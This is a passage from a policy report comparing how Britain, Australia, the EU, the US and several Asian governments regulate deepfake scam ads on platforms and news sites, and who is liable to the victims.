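| Measures | Identity checks, disclosure and prompt removal | "Risk-based" checks, monitoring and removal | Face matching and priority for user reports; advertiser verification by January 31, 2027 |
| Legally binding | No | No | Yes |
| Who follows up | Ministries and an expert panel | Financial regulators | An authority within the police |
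| Maximum penalty | None | None | S$1 million, plus S$100,000 a day after conviction |

Even in Singapore, the authority relies partly on what Meta tells it. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Whether Meta Complied with Implementation Directive* (2025) says the authority would assess Meta's compliance with the first order using documents Meta had to submit by October 31, 2025. The authority can also compare those documents with victims' police reports, and it can seek a penalty. Japan's ministries can compare companies' answers with police figures too, but if the two don't match, they can only ask again.

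None of the three governments' measures clearly covered ads that Taboola or Google places beside newspaper articles. Singapore's orders to Meta apply to Facebook, and its new rules for advertisers apply to the three social media platforms and a few e-commerce services. A scammer whom Facebook rejects in Singapore could therefore still try to buy ad space on a news site.

Hong Kong's charter applies to ads on the signatories' own platforms. Microsoft signed it, but Taboola and Outbrain didn't. The charter may therefore cover Microsoft's news portal, MSN, where Qurium found that scam marketers had bought ads, although the government's description of the charter mentions only messaging, social media, video and search.

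Japan came closest to addressing ads on news sites, because its requests went to LINE Yahoo, which shows ads beside news on Yahoo! JAPAN, and to Google, which places ads on other companies' sites. But the ministries described their targets as social media and similar services used to draw people into fraud. The six services they named, including YouTube and Instagram, accounted for about 67% of the cases that began with an ad in 2025. Another 18% began on what police call investment sites. The remaining 15% or so began elsewhere, and the published figures don't show how many of those victims were reading the news.

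## Britain and Australia: duties for large platforms and the gap for news sites

Britain and Australia have passed laws with much higher maximum fines for platforms than Singapore's. The laws cover scam ads on Facebook and in Google's search results, but not the ones that Taboola or Google places beside newspaper articles. Britain's duties on paid ads are not yet in force.

### What the Online Safety Act requires

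Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest social media services and search engines to have "proportionate systems and processes" against fraudulent ads. The systems must be designed to stop people from encountering the ads, limit how long they stay up and remove them quickly once the company knows about them. Ofcom's *Annex 2* (2026) lists the offences that make a paid ad fraudulent, which include fraud by false representation and illegal promotion of financial products. A fake Martin Lewis ad for a crypto platform would almost certainly count as fraudulent. The Richard Branson diabetes ad probably would too, since it used a false endorsement to sell a product.

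A platform could have good systems and still miss some ads, so one deepfake on Facebook wouldn't prove that Meta had broken the law. Taiwan's law is stricter in this respect, and its digital ministry has fined Meta over individual ads.

Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* lists the services with these duties. Eleven are in Category 1: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Quora, Reddit, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok, WhatsApp, X and YouTube. Category 2A contains Google Search, Bing and the AI search functions in ChatGPT and Facebook. Services in Category 2B, such as eBay and Nextdoor, have no duties on fraudulent ads.

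Since March 2025, the Act has required platforms to deal with fraudulent posts by ordinary users, including deepfakes. Its duties for paid ads have yet to start, even if an ad uses the same video. Some posts are hard to classify because a user publishes them normally and then pays to "boost" them to more people. Ofcom leaves it to the platform to decide initially which rules apply.

### Why ads on news sites fall outside

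The Act's definition of a paid ad covers ads on news sites. An ad meets the definition if the provider of the service receives payment for it, directly or through someone else, and the parties have agreed on the system that decides where the ad goes. The Lewis ad on Yahoo fits it, because the fraudster paid Taboola and Taboola paid Yahoo.

The gap arises because the duties cover only two categories of service. Category 1 is for services where users share content with each other, and Category 2A is for search engines. A newspaper mostly publishes its own articles, and the Act exempts sites where users can only comment on what the site publishes. So a newspaper can fall outside both categories, even one with tens of millions of readers. Taboola and the demand-side platforms also fall outside them because they are neither social networks nor search engines.

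The rules for search engines don't help much either. Google Search will be responsible for the ads in its results and for the page that opens when someone clicks one. The duty doesn't apply if someone clicks an unpaid result and sees a fake endorsement beside a newspaper article. The register also lists services rather than whole companies, so Google will have duties for Google Search and YouTube but not for DV360 or its ad exchange.

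When the government backed Ofcom's proposals on December 1, 2026, Treasury minister Lucy Rigby said people would expect a newspaper to take a scam ad out of print immediately, but that social media seemed to be treated differently, according to Anadolu's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams*. The comparison works for printed newspapers, but the proposals would not give a publisher or its ad network any duty over scam ads on the newspaper's website.

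### Ofcom's draft code

Ofcom (2026) set out nearly 40 measures on July 10, 2026. Among other things, it wants large platforms to check advertisers' identities and financial licences, work out which signs suggest fraud on their own service, protect honest advertisers from account hijacking, and stop banned advertisers from returning. Senior managers would be accountable for this work.

Some of the measures address problems that researchers and regulators have already encountered. Organisations with fraud expertise would get a dedicated channel for reporting ads and an ad library detailed enough to identify scams. Companies that offer AI tools for making ads would have to test how fraudsters could misuse them. This would apply to tools like the one that offered to improve a Reuters reporter's test ads on Facebook. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 1* (2026) says that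 no major platform currently has all the proposed measures in place. Ofcom planned to consult separately in autumn 2026 on requiring software that looks for fraudulent ads before anyone reports them.

A company that breaches its duties could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. If all of Meta's 2024 revenue qualified, 10% would be about $16 billion, roughly what Meta had projected earning that year from ads for scams and banned goods. In the most serious cases, Ofcom could ask a court to order payment or advertising companies to withdraw their services from the platform.

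One measure does apply to open display advertising. Some of the listed platforms fill part of their ad space through outside intermediaries, and Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 2* (2026) recognises that they may not know who the advertiser is or be able to see the ad once it is live. They would have to use "all reasonable endeavours" to get an equivalent check from the intermediaries. For example, a listed platform could tell its supply-side platform to accept ads only from verified advertisers, and the supply-side platform could then require verification from the demand-side platforms that send it bids. The listed platform would have to record any measure it couldn't apply and what it did instead.

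Ofcom says a step can be reasonable even if it reduces a platform's revenue. It hopes the measure will also encourage intermediaries to filter out criminals more widely. This could help newspapers that use the same intermediaries, but the effect may be small. Most of the listed platforms sell ads mainly through their own systems, so Ofcom expects the measure to apply only in limited circumstances. An intermediary could also do the extra checks only for ads going to the listed platforms, and still accept unverified advertisers for other sites.

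### What became of the Online Advertising Programme

The British government had planned to deal with the rest of the advertising chain separately. In 2022 it consulted on its Online Advertising Programme, a review of all the rules for digital advertising. IAB UK's *UK Government sets out new strategy to tackle online fraud* (2023) reports that a strategy from May 2023 left fraudulent online ads to this programme. That July, the government said it would legislate against illegal ads and that the law would cover intermediaries and publishers, but no such law followed.

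The British government set up a taskforce of officials and advertising companies, which first met on July 27, 2023, according to *Online Advertising Taskforce* from the culture department (DCMS). DCMS chairs the taskforce, whose work relies on voluntary standards.

In March 2026, the Home Office acknowledged in its *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* that programmatic advertising "largely falls outside the current scope" of the Online Safety Act, and that limited checks let criminals into legitimate advertising channels. The Home Office and DCMS have asked the trade body IAB UK to work with them on improving transparency and tackling malicious ads, and to report to ministers in early 2027. If the partnership and market incentives don't achieve enough, the government says it will legislate during this Parliament, which can last until 2029.

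The promise to legislate is stronger than anything the taskforce can impose. But the government has promised legislation on this before, and it hasn't tied the new promise to a target, such as a fall in scam ads on news sites, so ministers could accept modest progress as enough.

The partnership's first phase mapped how companies use existing standards. In *Connecting the dots on fraudulent advertising and transparency*, Coogan Jobes (2026), IAB UK's head of policy, argues for understanding what is in place before deciding what is missing. Coogan Jobes says companies have adopted the standards inconsistently and promises a plan by the end of 2026. Minutes from the Online Advertising Taskforce (2026) show that members discussed the results on July 2 and agreed to a second phase.

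Starting with existing standards is sensible if they address fake endorsements, but companies could adopt ads.txt, sellers.json and IAB UK's Gold Standard certificate and still show such ads to real readers. The first two don't reveal who bought an ad. According to Ofcom, one of the Gold Standard's main aims is to reduce ad fraud, which harms advertisers rather than the public.

### The scam ad alert system

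News sites do have a shared warning system. Since 2020 the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the advertising industry funds, has run a scam ad alert system with social media platforms and ad networks. It relies on people reporting ads through the ASA's *Report an online scam ad* form. If the ASA decides a paid ad is a scam, it sends the details to all the participating companies, and to the publisher if the ad was on a publisher's site. They look for the ad, remove it and can suspend the advertiser. A company can also block an ad that hasn't yet appeared on its service, so a report from one newspaper's reader can protect readers elsewhere.

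This makes the alert system broader than the Online Safety Act but weaker. The ASA can't fine a company for responding slowly, and it can't send an alert until someone reports an ad.

Deepfakes make both parts of the process harder. A reader who believes the video won't report it, and small edits like those in Canada can stop a video from matching the one in the alert. In an ASA survey that Ofcom cites, 44% of British adults online were concerned about deepfakes in advertising. People who are concerned may still fail to recognise the ads. In Ofcom's own research, 80% felt confident, after an explanation, that they could identify paid ads, but only 3% got all six examples right.

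The ASA has also tested a set of principles for intermediaries and platforms. Ofcom reports that some participants made it easier to report ads, and that the pilot found improvements in removing ads that broke the advertising code. The companies had volunteered, though, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how others would behave.

### Australia's case against Meta

Australia first tried to hold Meta responsible under existing consumer law. In March 2022 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Meta over Facebook ads in which well-known people, including Dick Smith, seemed to recommend cryptocurrency schemes. The ACCC said one person had lost more than A$650,000. This case is separate from Andrew Forrest's lawsuit in the United States.

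The ACCC alleged that Meta engaged in misleading conduct itself or was knowingly involved in the advertisers' conduct. It argued that Meta knew about the ads and didn't do enough to stop them. In 2024 it also alleged that 58% of the cryptocurrency ads examined on Facebook were scams or broke Meta's policies. Meta is contesting the case.

The legal question is difficult because the advertiser, not Meta, made the false claims. The case had not gone to trial by February 2025, when Australia's parliament passed a law that requires platforms themselves to act against scams.

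### The Scams Prevention Framework

The Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 applies to businesses in sectors that the government chooses. These businesses must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, report information about them to the regulator, and have a process for complaints. They must also have plans for managing the risk of scams and make senior staff responsible for those plans. The ACCC would only have to show that Meta had failed in these duties, not that it had endorsed or repeated the claims in a deepfake.

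The most serious breaches carry a maximum fine of more than A$50 million, or three times the benefit the company gained if that is higher. If a court can't work out the benefit, it can use 30% of the company's turnover during the breach instead. The Act also protects a company that pauses suspicious activity for up to 28 days while it investigates, provided it acts reasonably. A platform can therefore suspend an advertiser without reaching the 95% certainty that Meta required for a ban.

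Victims can first complain to the company. If that doesn't resolve the complaint, they can go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), which the government chose as the single outside body for these disputes. They can also sue for damages. Libatique (2026), in *Scams Prevention Framework applications open for AFCA membership*, reports that companies could start applying to join AFCA's scheme in July 2026.

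In May 2026 the government designated banking, telecommunications and certain digital platforms as the first sectors. Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026* (2026) defines three kinds of platform: instant messaging, internet search and social media. These do not include open display advertising. DECA (2026), an industry group for digital asset businesses, also describes the platform sector as limited to these three services.

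The framework does not seem to cover a platform's wider advertising business either. In *Consultation questions*, published with the draft designation, the Treasury said it intended the code to cover paid ads on search engines but not ordinary search results. That would include a fake endorsement at the top of a Google search, but not one that Google places on a newspaper's page. The fake bitcoin ads that Guardian Australia investigated in 2020 were Google ads on news sites, so the framework would leave out the kind of ad that made the problem well known in Australia.

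The gap also affects compensation. Someone who sees a deepfake of Forrest on Facebook and sends their savings to a fake broker could seek compensation from Meta and their bank if both failed in their duties. If they saw the same ad on a newspaper's site, they could still claim against the bank, but the framework would give them no claim against the newspaper, Taboola or the demand-side platform.

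Australia could close this gap more easily than Britain. Its minister can designate another sector through a legal instrument, whereas Britain would probably need a new Act. The Australian Treasury's *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams* (2025) already describes banks, telecommunications providers and the chosen platforms as the "first sectors".

*Banks, telcos and digital platforms are now legally accountable for scam prevention* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the framework took effect on July 1, 2026, but Netcraft (2026), which sells protection against online scams, gives March 31, 2027, as the date of full effect. The government was still consulting on detailed industry codes in June. On August 31, the Federal Register of Legislation (2026) published rules that added tests based on users and revenue, and exceptions for some digital platforms.

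By early December 2026, the rules in the two countries stood as follows:

| Measure | Status | Ads on news sites |
|---|---|---|
| British duties on fraudulent posts by users | In force since March 2025 | Not covered |
| British duties on fraudulent paid ads | Passed in 2023, expected to start in 2027 | Not covered |
| Ofcom's code for those ads | Draft; consultation closed October 2, 2026; final decisions due by mid-2027 | Possible indirect effect through intermediaries |
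| British law on open display advertising | Promised if voluntary work falls short | Would probably be covered |
| ASA alerts | Operating, voluntary | Covered |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | In effect since July 2026, with full effect due in March 2027 | Not covered |

Ministers supported Ofcom's draft in December, but that didn't bring it into force. Ofcom was still considering responses to its consultation, according to Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026).

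### Whether to extend the duties

The first argument for including intermediaries is that they don't bear the loss when a check fails. An online shop that sells fake goods can face chargebacks, where a bank reverses the customer's payment and charges the shop a fee. Ofcom points out that a company selling ads faces chargebacks only if the advertiser disputes the bill. A fraudster whose ad is bringing in victims has no reason to do that. The intermediary and the publisher keep their money, and the loss falls on the victim and sometimes the victim's bank.

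Ofcom cites a study in which online ads outside social media accounted for 11% of scam and fraud experiences. That category may include search ads and sites unrelated to news, so the share from news sites is probably lower. Still, 11% is large enough that a law limited to social media and search looks incomplete. Stricter checks on Facebook could also lead scammers to buy more ads on news sites, although nobody has measured whether this happens in Britain or Australia.

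Publishers can reasonably object that they can't afford to vet every advertiser. A local newspaper may have no advertising staff able to check company documents from abroad, and may not see an ad before it appears. Even if the law put the duty on intermediaries, some of the cost could reach publishers. Ofcom expects intermediaries that control important parts of the market to pass on extra costs through higher fees, while those with more competitors may have to absorb them.

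The cost of verifying an advertiser depends heavily on how many companies repeat the check. A vendor quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. If an advertiser spends $5,000 on a million impressions across 100 news sites, one $20 check by the demand-side platform would cost 0.4% of that spending. Separate checks by all 100 sites would cost $2,000, or 40%. A duty to verify advertisers therefore makes much more sense for the company that opens the account than for each publisher.

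When companies rely on a single check, its mistakes affect everyone further along the chain. The scammer that Google verified under a Vodafone name would have looked trustworthy to every publisher that accepted the result. Other companies can use different evidence to catch a fraudster who has fooled the first check, so they don't need to check the same documents again. A supply-side platform can scan the ad and look for unusual patterns across many buyers, and a publisher can pass on readers' complaints.

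No single company sees the whole path of an ad, which is a better reason to divide the duties than to impose none. The demand-side platform could verify the advertiser, the supply-side platform could keep a record of who supplied each ad, and the publisher could report suspicious ads and refuse to work with companies that ignore its reports. Native networks such as Taboola could do most of this themselves, since they deal with both advertisers and publishers.

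Ofcom's draft relies on contracts to require checks along the advertising chain, which may work for a platform with millions of users and plenty of ad space to sell. A small newspaper has much less power to make Google change how it admits advertisers to DV360. Taiwan's law would leave a newspaper in the same position. A direct duty on the intermediaries would spare small publishers from negotiating for checks they can't carry out themselves.

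## The European Union and the United States: who is liable for the ad

In the European Union and the United States, much of the argument is about who pays once an ad has cost someone money. An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. A native advertising network such as Taboola runs a deepfake ad in which a well-known television doctor seems to recommend a trading platform, and the ad appears on a newspaper's website. Petra, a retired reader, clicks on it and leaves her phone number on a page that imitates a news article. Over several weeks of calls, she transfers €9,000 to a fake broker.

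The scammers owe Petra the money under any of these laws, but she has little chance of finding them. She can realistically pursue only the network, the newspaper and her bank.

### What a host has to know

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, limits the liability of companies that store other people's content. Under Article 6, a hosting service isn't liable for illegal content if it doesn't know about it, or if it removes it quickly after finding out. In a claim for damages, it also loses this protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. Article 8 prevents governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store.

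A host often learns about an ad from a notice. Under Article 16, anyone can send one, and the notice gives the host knowledge if a careful company could recognise the content as illegal without a detailed legal examination. The notice should include the exact location of the content, usually a web address. This is easy to give for a Facebook post, but the address of a newspaper article is much less useful because the next visitor may see a different ad beside it. Petra would need something like the click string that Google asks publishers to save.

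The native network probably counts as a host, since it stores the headline and picture the advertiser submits. A demand-side platform that stores the ad may count too. But the EU's Court of Justice has denied this protection to companies that play an active part in the content. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), it gave the example of a marketplace that helps sellers optimise how they present their offers. Petra's lawyer could argue that a network does the same when it tests which headlines attract the most clicks.

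The ad usually loads from the network's servers, so the newspaper doesn't store it and may be unable to use the protection for hosts. Even without that protection, the newspaper is liable only if Petra has a claim under national law. German courts, for example, have generally held newspapers responsible for an advertiser's unlawful ad only if the violation was serious and easy to spot. A newspaper that never saw the ad has a strong defence.

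Petra also needs a claim against the network under national law, because the DSA removes a defence without creating a general right to compensation. She would have to show that the network knew about the ad before she clicked, that it failed to act quickly, and that the ad led to her loss. A first notice that arrived after her click would not help her. Since some scam ads run for only a few hours, many victims would have clicked before anyone sent a notice.

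The DSA's advertising rules help Petra even less. They require online platforms to show who paid for an ad, and the largest platforms to keep a public ad library. But they cover only ads that a platform shows on its own interface, and a newspaper with a comment section generally doesn't count as a platform.

The largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce risks such as fraud. After the European Commission asked Meta how it handled scam ads, a Commission spokesman said in 2025 that there were "doubts about compliance", according to the Reuters investigation that Carrier Management republished. PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026) reports that the Commission has accused Meta, in a preliminary finding, of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from these ads. A final decision could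 lead to a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover, but victims would not receive any of that money.

A final decision on Facebook could still help some victims, because Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a company's breach of the law. Someone who lost money through a Facebook ad could rely on the Commission's evidence. But Petra saw her ad on a newspaper's site, and the decision would not cover the network that placed it.

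### Copies of a known deepfake

Scammers can make a notice almost useless by posting a slightly different version of the same video. A court in Frankfurt dealt with this problem in March 2025, in a case brought by Eckart von Hirschhausen, a German physician and television presenter. Deepfake videos on Meta's platform made him appear to advertise weight-loss products.

The Higher Regional Court held that once Hirschhausen had reported one video, Meta also had to find and block nearly identical ones without waiting for another report. These include versions with a different crop, size, colour filter or frame, or a caption that doesn't change the meaning. The scammers in Canada made these kinds of edits.

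Hirschhausen's report gave Meta something specific to look for, and the court did not require it to search for every possible deepfake of him. The ruling is therefore consistent with the DSA's ban on general monitoring. He won only in part, and the case concerned an interim order to stop the videos, so the ruling doesn't show that a person who lost money could recover it from Meta.

If the same reasoning applied to news sites, then once someone reported the fake doctor ad on one newspaper's site to the native network, the network would have to look for near-copies on every other site it serves. Petra's claim would then be stronger even if nobody had reported the version she saw. But courts elsewhere in the EU don't have to follow the Frankfurt court, and a new script with the same cloned voice might be different enough to require a new report.

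### Using data protection law

In Poland, Rafał Brzoska, the founder of the parcel company InPost, turned instead to data protection law after fake ads used him and his wife, the television presenter Omenaa Mensah. In August 2024 the head of Poland's data protection office ordered Meta to stop showing false ads with Brzoska's data and image to people in Poland for three months. A similar order covered Mensah.

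The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Ireland's regulator normally leads on Meta because the company's European headquarters is there, but other national regulators can impose urgent measures for up to three months. This let Poland act quickly without proving that the investment in each ad was fraudulent. It also made the order temporary and limited its protection to the people it named, much like Singapore's first order to Meta.

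The Court of Justice went much further in *Russmedia* on December 2, 2025. A user of Publi24, Russmedia's Romanian classifieds site, had posted an ad that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed the ad within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

Such a quick removal would normally protect Russmedia under the rules for hosts, but the court held that Russmedia could not use those rules to excuse a breach of the GDPR. It treated Russmedia as a controller, meaning a company that helps decide why and how personal data is used, because Russmedia published the ads for its own commercial purposes and its terms let it copy, change and distribute them. Russmedia therefore shared responsibility with the anonymous person who posted the ad.

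Before publication, a site in this position must:

1. identify ads that contain sensitive personal data, such as information about someone's health, sex life or political opinions
2. check whether the advertiser is the person the data is about
3. refuse the ad if not, unless that person has given explicit consent or another exception in the GDPR applies

It must also take security measures to make it harder for others to copy such ads onto other sites.

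These checks would catch many celebrity deepfakes before anyone saw them, since a scammer can't show that the celebrity consented. But a celebrity's face or voice isn't automatically sensitive data. An ad in which the television doctor claims to have cured his own diabetes would contain sensitive data about his health even though the claim is false, as the ad in *Russmedia* was. If he only recommends a trading platform, as in Petra's case, the ad probably contains nothing sensitive. The GDPR still applies to his name and image, but *Russmedia*'s duty to check before publication may not.

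Automated ad sales also make it difficult to decide who the controller is. The native network resembles Russmedia in that it sets the terms, can refuse any ad, decides where each one appears and earns money from it. It also receives the ad before any reader sees it, so it has time to check. A demand-side platform usually has time too, because the advertiser uploads the picture or video before the auction, which may last only a fraction of a second.

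The case against the newspaper is weaker. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a website that embedded Facebook's "Like" button shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook. A lawyer could argue that a newspaper that embeds an ad box shares responsibility for what appears in it. But that case concerned visitors' data, and the website was responsible only for the steps it helped decide. A newspaper that doesn't choose the ad or see it in advance has much less influence over the doctor's data than Russmedia had over its own listings.

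Even a broad reading of *Russmedia* would mostly help the doctor, because Petra's complaint is that she lost money, not that a network misused information about her. She might benefit indirectly if the threat of claims by celebrities made networks check for consent. That threat could be a strong incentive, because networks could no longer defend themselves by showing that they had removed the ad promptly.

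### Banks first, then platforms

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation comes closest to making an online company pay for a victim's loss. In November 2025, the European Parliament's *Payment services deal* announced that platforms that left fraudulent content online after someone reported it would be liable to banks. The final text is much narrower than the announcement suggests.

It is also not yet law. The EU's member states adopted it in the Council on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved it on December 1 and that the final vote is due on December 14. Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably from late 2028.

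The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the agreed text. Under Article 59, a consumer's bank must refund them if a fraudster tricked them by posing as that bank and using its channels, such as its phone number or a copy of its website. The victim has to tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. It can refuse if it proves that the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent.

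Article 78 lets the bank recover the money from a hosting service that has lost its protection under the DSA, for instance because it knew about the illegal content and left it up. The rule isn't limited to large platforms, so a native network or a demand-side platform could have to pay if it counts as a host. The rule doesn't mention ad exchanges or publishers, and a newspaper that merely displays an ad from the network's server probably wouldn't be covered.

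This would not help Petra, because the caller posed as a broker and, as The Portugal Brief points out, the refund for impersonation doesn't cover fraudsters who pose as investment advisers. Her bank would not owe her a refund under Article 59, so it would have nothing to recover from the network. The typical celebrity investment scam therefore falls outside the rule, even if the network ignored repeated reports about the ad.

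The result could change if the scammers also impersonated Petra's bank. Suppose that after her first payment, someone called from what looked like the bank's number and told her to move her savings to a "safe" account. She could claim a refund of that transfer. The bank could then try to recover the money from the network, but it would have to show that the original ad led to the transfer.

Petra's position would also be different if a caller had remote access to her computer, as Annika Gustafson's supposed adviser did, and used it to send money without her permission. That payment would be unauthorised. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) explains that under current law a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can seek the money back from the customer afterwards.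 The October 2026 ruling concerned a Polish woman who lost about €700 after typing her login details into a fake bank website. The new Regulation will give banks up to 15 business days to investigate first if they have good reason to suspect gross negligence.

A victim who makes the payment herself because someone has lied to her falls between these cases. The Regulation's introduction says courts should consider the conditions in which a customer gave consent, and that manipulation can affect the "integrity" of that consent. Petra's lawyer could use this to argue that she never truly authorised the payments. But the same passage rejects a refund for every fraudulent payment, because of the cost and the risk that customers would become less careful. If a court accepted the argument for all investment scams, the limits in Article 59 would have little purpose.

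Petra's better argument may be that nobody checked the payment. Article 83 requires both her bank and the recipient's bank to look for signs of fraud before the money becomes available. If her bank can't show that both did so, it must refund her. She wouldn't have to prove that a deepfake caused her loss, or even that she saw an ad. But a bank that ran its software and missed the fraud has still done the monitoring, so she may get nothing. If her bank does refund her on this ground, it can't recover the money from the host under the rule for illegal content.

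The Regulation may help more by requiring banks to tell hosting services when online content has led to payment fraud. Banks hear from victims who may never think of contacting an ad network. If several customers fell for the same fake doctor, their bank could give the network clear knowledge of the ad. The network would then risk losing its protection under the DSA, including in claims under national law by people who saw the ad later.

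A separate rule requires the largest platforms and search engines to ask financial advertisers for evidence that they are authorised, try to check it against official registers, and refuse those who don't provide it. The rule covers Facebook and Google Search but not an independent native ad network or the newspaper. It also doesn't clearly cover DV360, which Google exempted from its own licence check in Britain.

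According to the law firm Freshfields, negotiators discussed special liability rules for major technology companies but dropped all of them except the banks' right to recover money from hosts. Carrier Management reports that, according to internal documents, Meta estimated it could lose up to $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for users' scam losses, far more than the regulatory penalties it expected. The agreed rule will probably cost Meta much less than $9.3 billion, since most investment scams don't involve someone posing as the victim's bank.

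### A label that scammers won't use

The EU's AI Act also applies to the ad. Since August 2, 2026, it has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the image, audio or video is artificial. *Explaining deepfake* (Rijo, 2026) describes this labelling rule as binding. For most companies, the maximum fine for breaking it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

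A scammer will ignore the duty to disclose a deepfake, because the ad works only if people believe the doctor is really speaking. The duty falls on the person who makes the deepfake, so the ad network doesn't break it simply by showing the video. Taiwan's law is stronger here because it lets the government fine the platform if the disclosure is missing.

The AI Act may still make notices easier to write. The DSA's definition of illegal content includes content that breaks EU law, which arguably covers an undisclosed deepfake. Someone reporting the fake doctor might then only need to show that the video was AI-made and unlabelled, without proving that the trading platform was a fraud. But a missing label doesn't itself entitle Petra to compensation.

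### Why a notice is worth less in America

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online companies much stronger protection. Under Section 230, no provider of an "interactive computer service" shall be treated as the publisher or speaker of information from someone else. The native network and the newspaper can both use this defence for the advertiser's video. The newspaper is responsible for its own articles, but not normally for other people's ads on its website.

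An ad network usually keeps its protection even if it knows about the ad. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man had repeatedly complained to AOL about anonymous posts that falsely linked him to offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after his complaints. If Petra lived in Ohio, she could prove that the network had received dozens of reports about the fake doctor and still lose.

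The argument for this rule is that a company which became liable after every complaint would delete anything people complained about, true or false. That is a serious concern for political speech or restaurant reviews. The argument is less convincing for paid ads, because the company has a contract with the advertiser, takes the advertiser's money and can ask for identification before publishing anything. A wrongly rejected ad can also run later, once the advertiser has proved its identity.

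Section 230 doesn't protect a company that breaks its own promises. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), two people sued Meta over Facebook ads that they said had cheated them. They argued that Meta had promised in its terms to act against such ads. A federal appeals court let their contract claims continue but held that Section 230 barred other claims, including negligence. Petra probably has no contract with the network whose ad box appeared in her newspaper, so the ruling wouldn't help her much against the network. If she subscribes to the newspaper, she could look for a similar promise in its terms.

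The person in the deepfake may have another option, because Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law. Karen Hepp, a newsreader in Philadelphia, found that a dating ad on Facebook had used her photograph. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the exception covered her claim under Pennsylvania law for misuse of her likeness. An appeals court in California has read the exception as covering only federal law, so the result can depend on where the celebrity sues. As with *Russmedia*, the person who lost money has no such claim.

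### Andrew Forrest's case

Forrest, the mining magnate whose face appeared in the Australian bitcoin ads, found a different way to challenge Section 230. The law doesn't protect a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. Forrest argued that Meta's advertising tools had helped make the scam ads.

He said that more than 1,000 fraudulent ads featuring him had appeared on Facebook in Australia between April and November 2023. According to his complaint, Meta's systems could combine images, text and other material supplied by the advertiser into different versions of an ad, and work out which version would do best with which users. Meta replied that these were neutral tools that anyone could use, and that the scammers alone were responsible for the lies.

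In June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts, in California, refused to dismiss Forrest's case against Meta, allowing him to pursue claims that the company had been negligent and had misused his name and likeness. The judge found that what Meta's tools contributed to the ads was a disputed question of fact, so he couldn't dismiss the case under Section 230 at that stage. Forrest had also alleged that Meta earned more from the ads because they used his face.

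The decision was important because defendants often use Section 230 to end such cases before they have to hand over internal evidence. But at this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling didn't establish that Meta's tools made any ad more deceptive, or that Meta was liable.

It is unclear how much an advertising tool must contribute to a scam ad before the company providing the tool becomes liable. If the tool only crops the fake doctor's picture to fit a phone screen, the scammer is still responsible for everything false about it. If the tool writes "Doctor reveals how he retired early", it has added to the deception. Choosing the audience is harder to classify, because a system that learns to show the ad to retired people makes the fraud more effective without changing the ad's content.

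This argument could matter to native networks such as Taboola, which offers advertisers AI tools that can generate headlines and images. Petra would have to prove that the network's tool contributed to what deceived her, that the network failed to take reasonable care, and that her loss resulted. If the scammer uploaded a finished video and wrote the headline without the network's help, Forrest's argument would help her very little.

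The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and the state of Connecticut won an older case against LeadClick, an affiliate marketing network. LeadClick managed marketers who promoted weight-loss products through fake news sites with invented reporters and comments. Its staff knew about the sites, suggested changes to some of them, and bought advertising space on real news sites to resell to the marketers. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect LeadClick, and upheld an order to give up $11.9 million. The plaintiffs had evidence that LeadClick's staff took part in the deception, and a network that only ran an automated system would be much harder to hold liable.

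### Governments as plaintiffs

Government lawyers can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a company's own conduct. In December 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, accusing it of "knowingly and intentionally" exposing users to fraud and profiting from scams. According to Carrier Management, the suit cited Reuters's reporting on Meta's internal documents. Meta said it strongly disagreed with the allegations.

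A claim about what Meta knew and told the public is easier to separate from the scammers' words than a claim that Meta published a bad ad. But Meta can argue that the separation is artificial, because the harm still came from other people's ads. The suit also concerns Facebook and Instagram, not ads on news sites. Nobody has published comparable documents from a native ad network, so a government suing over the fake doctor on a newspaper's site would start with much weaker evidence of what the network knew.

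The FTC is considering a rule that would apply to more companies. The FTC's existing *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, adopted in 2024, prohibits posing as a government body, a business or one of their officials or agents. A rule like this helps victims because the FTC can seek refunds from those who break it, even though a 2021 Supreme Court decision left the agency with fewer ways to recover money in court. The FTC can also seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

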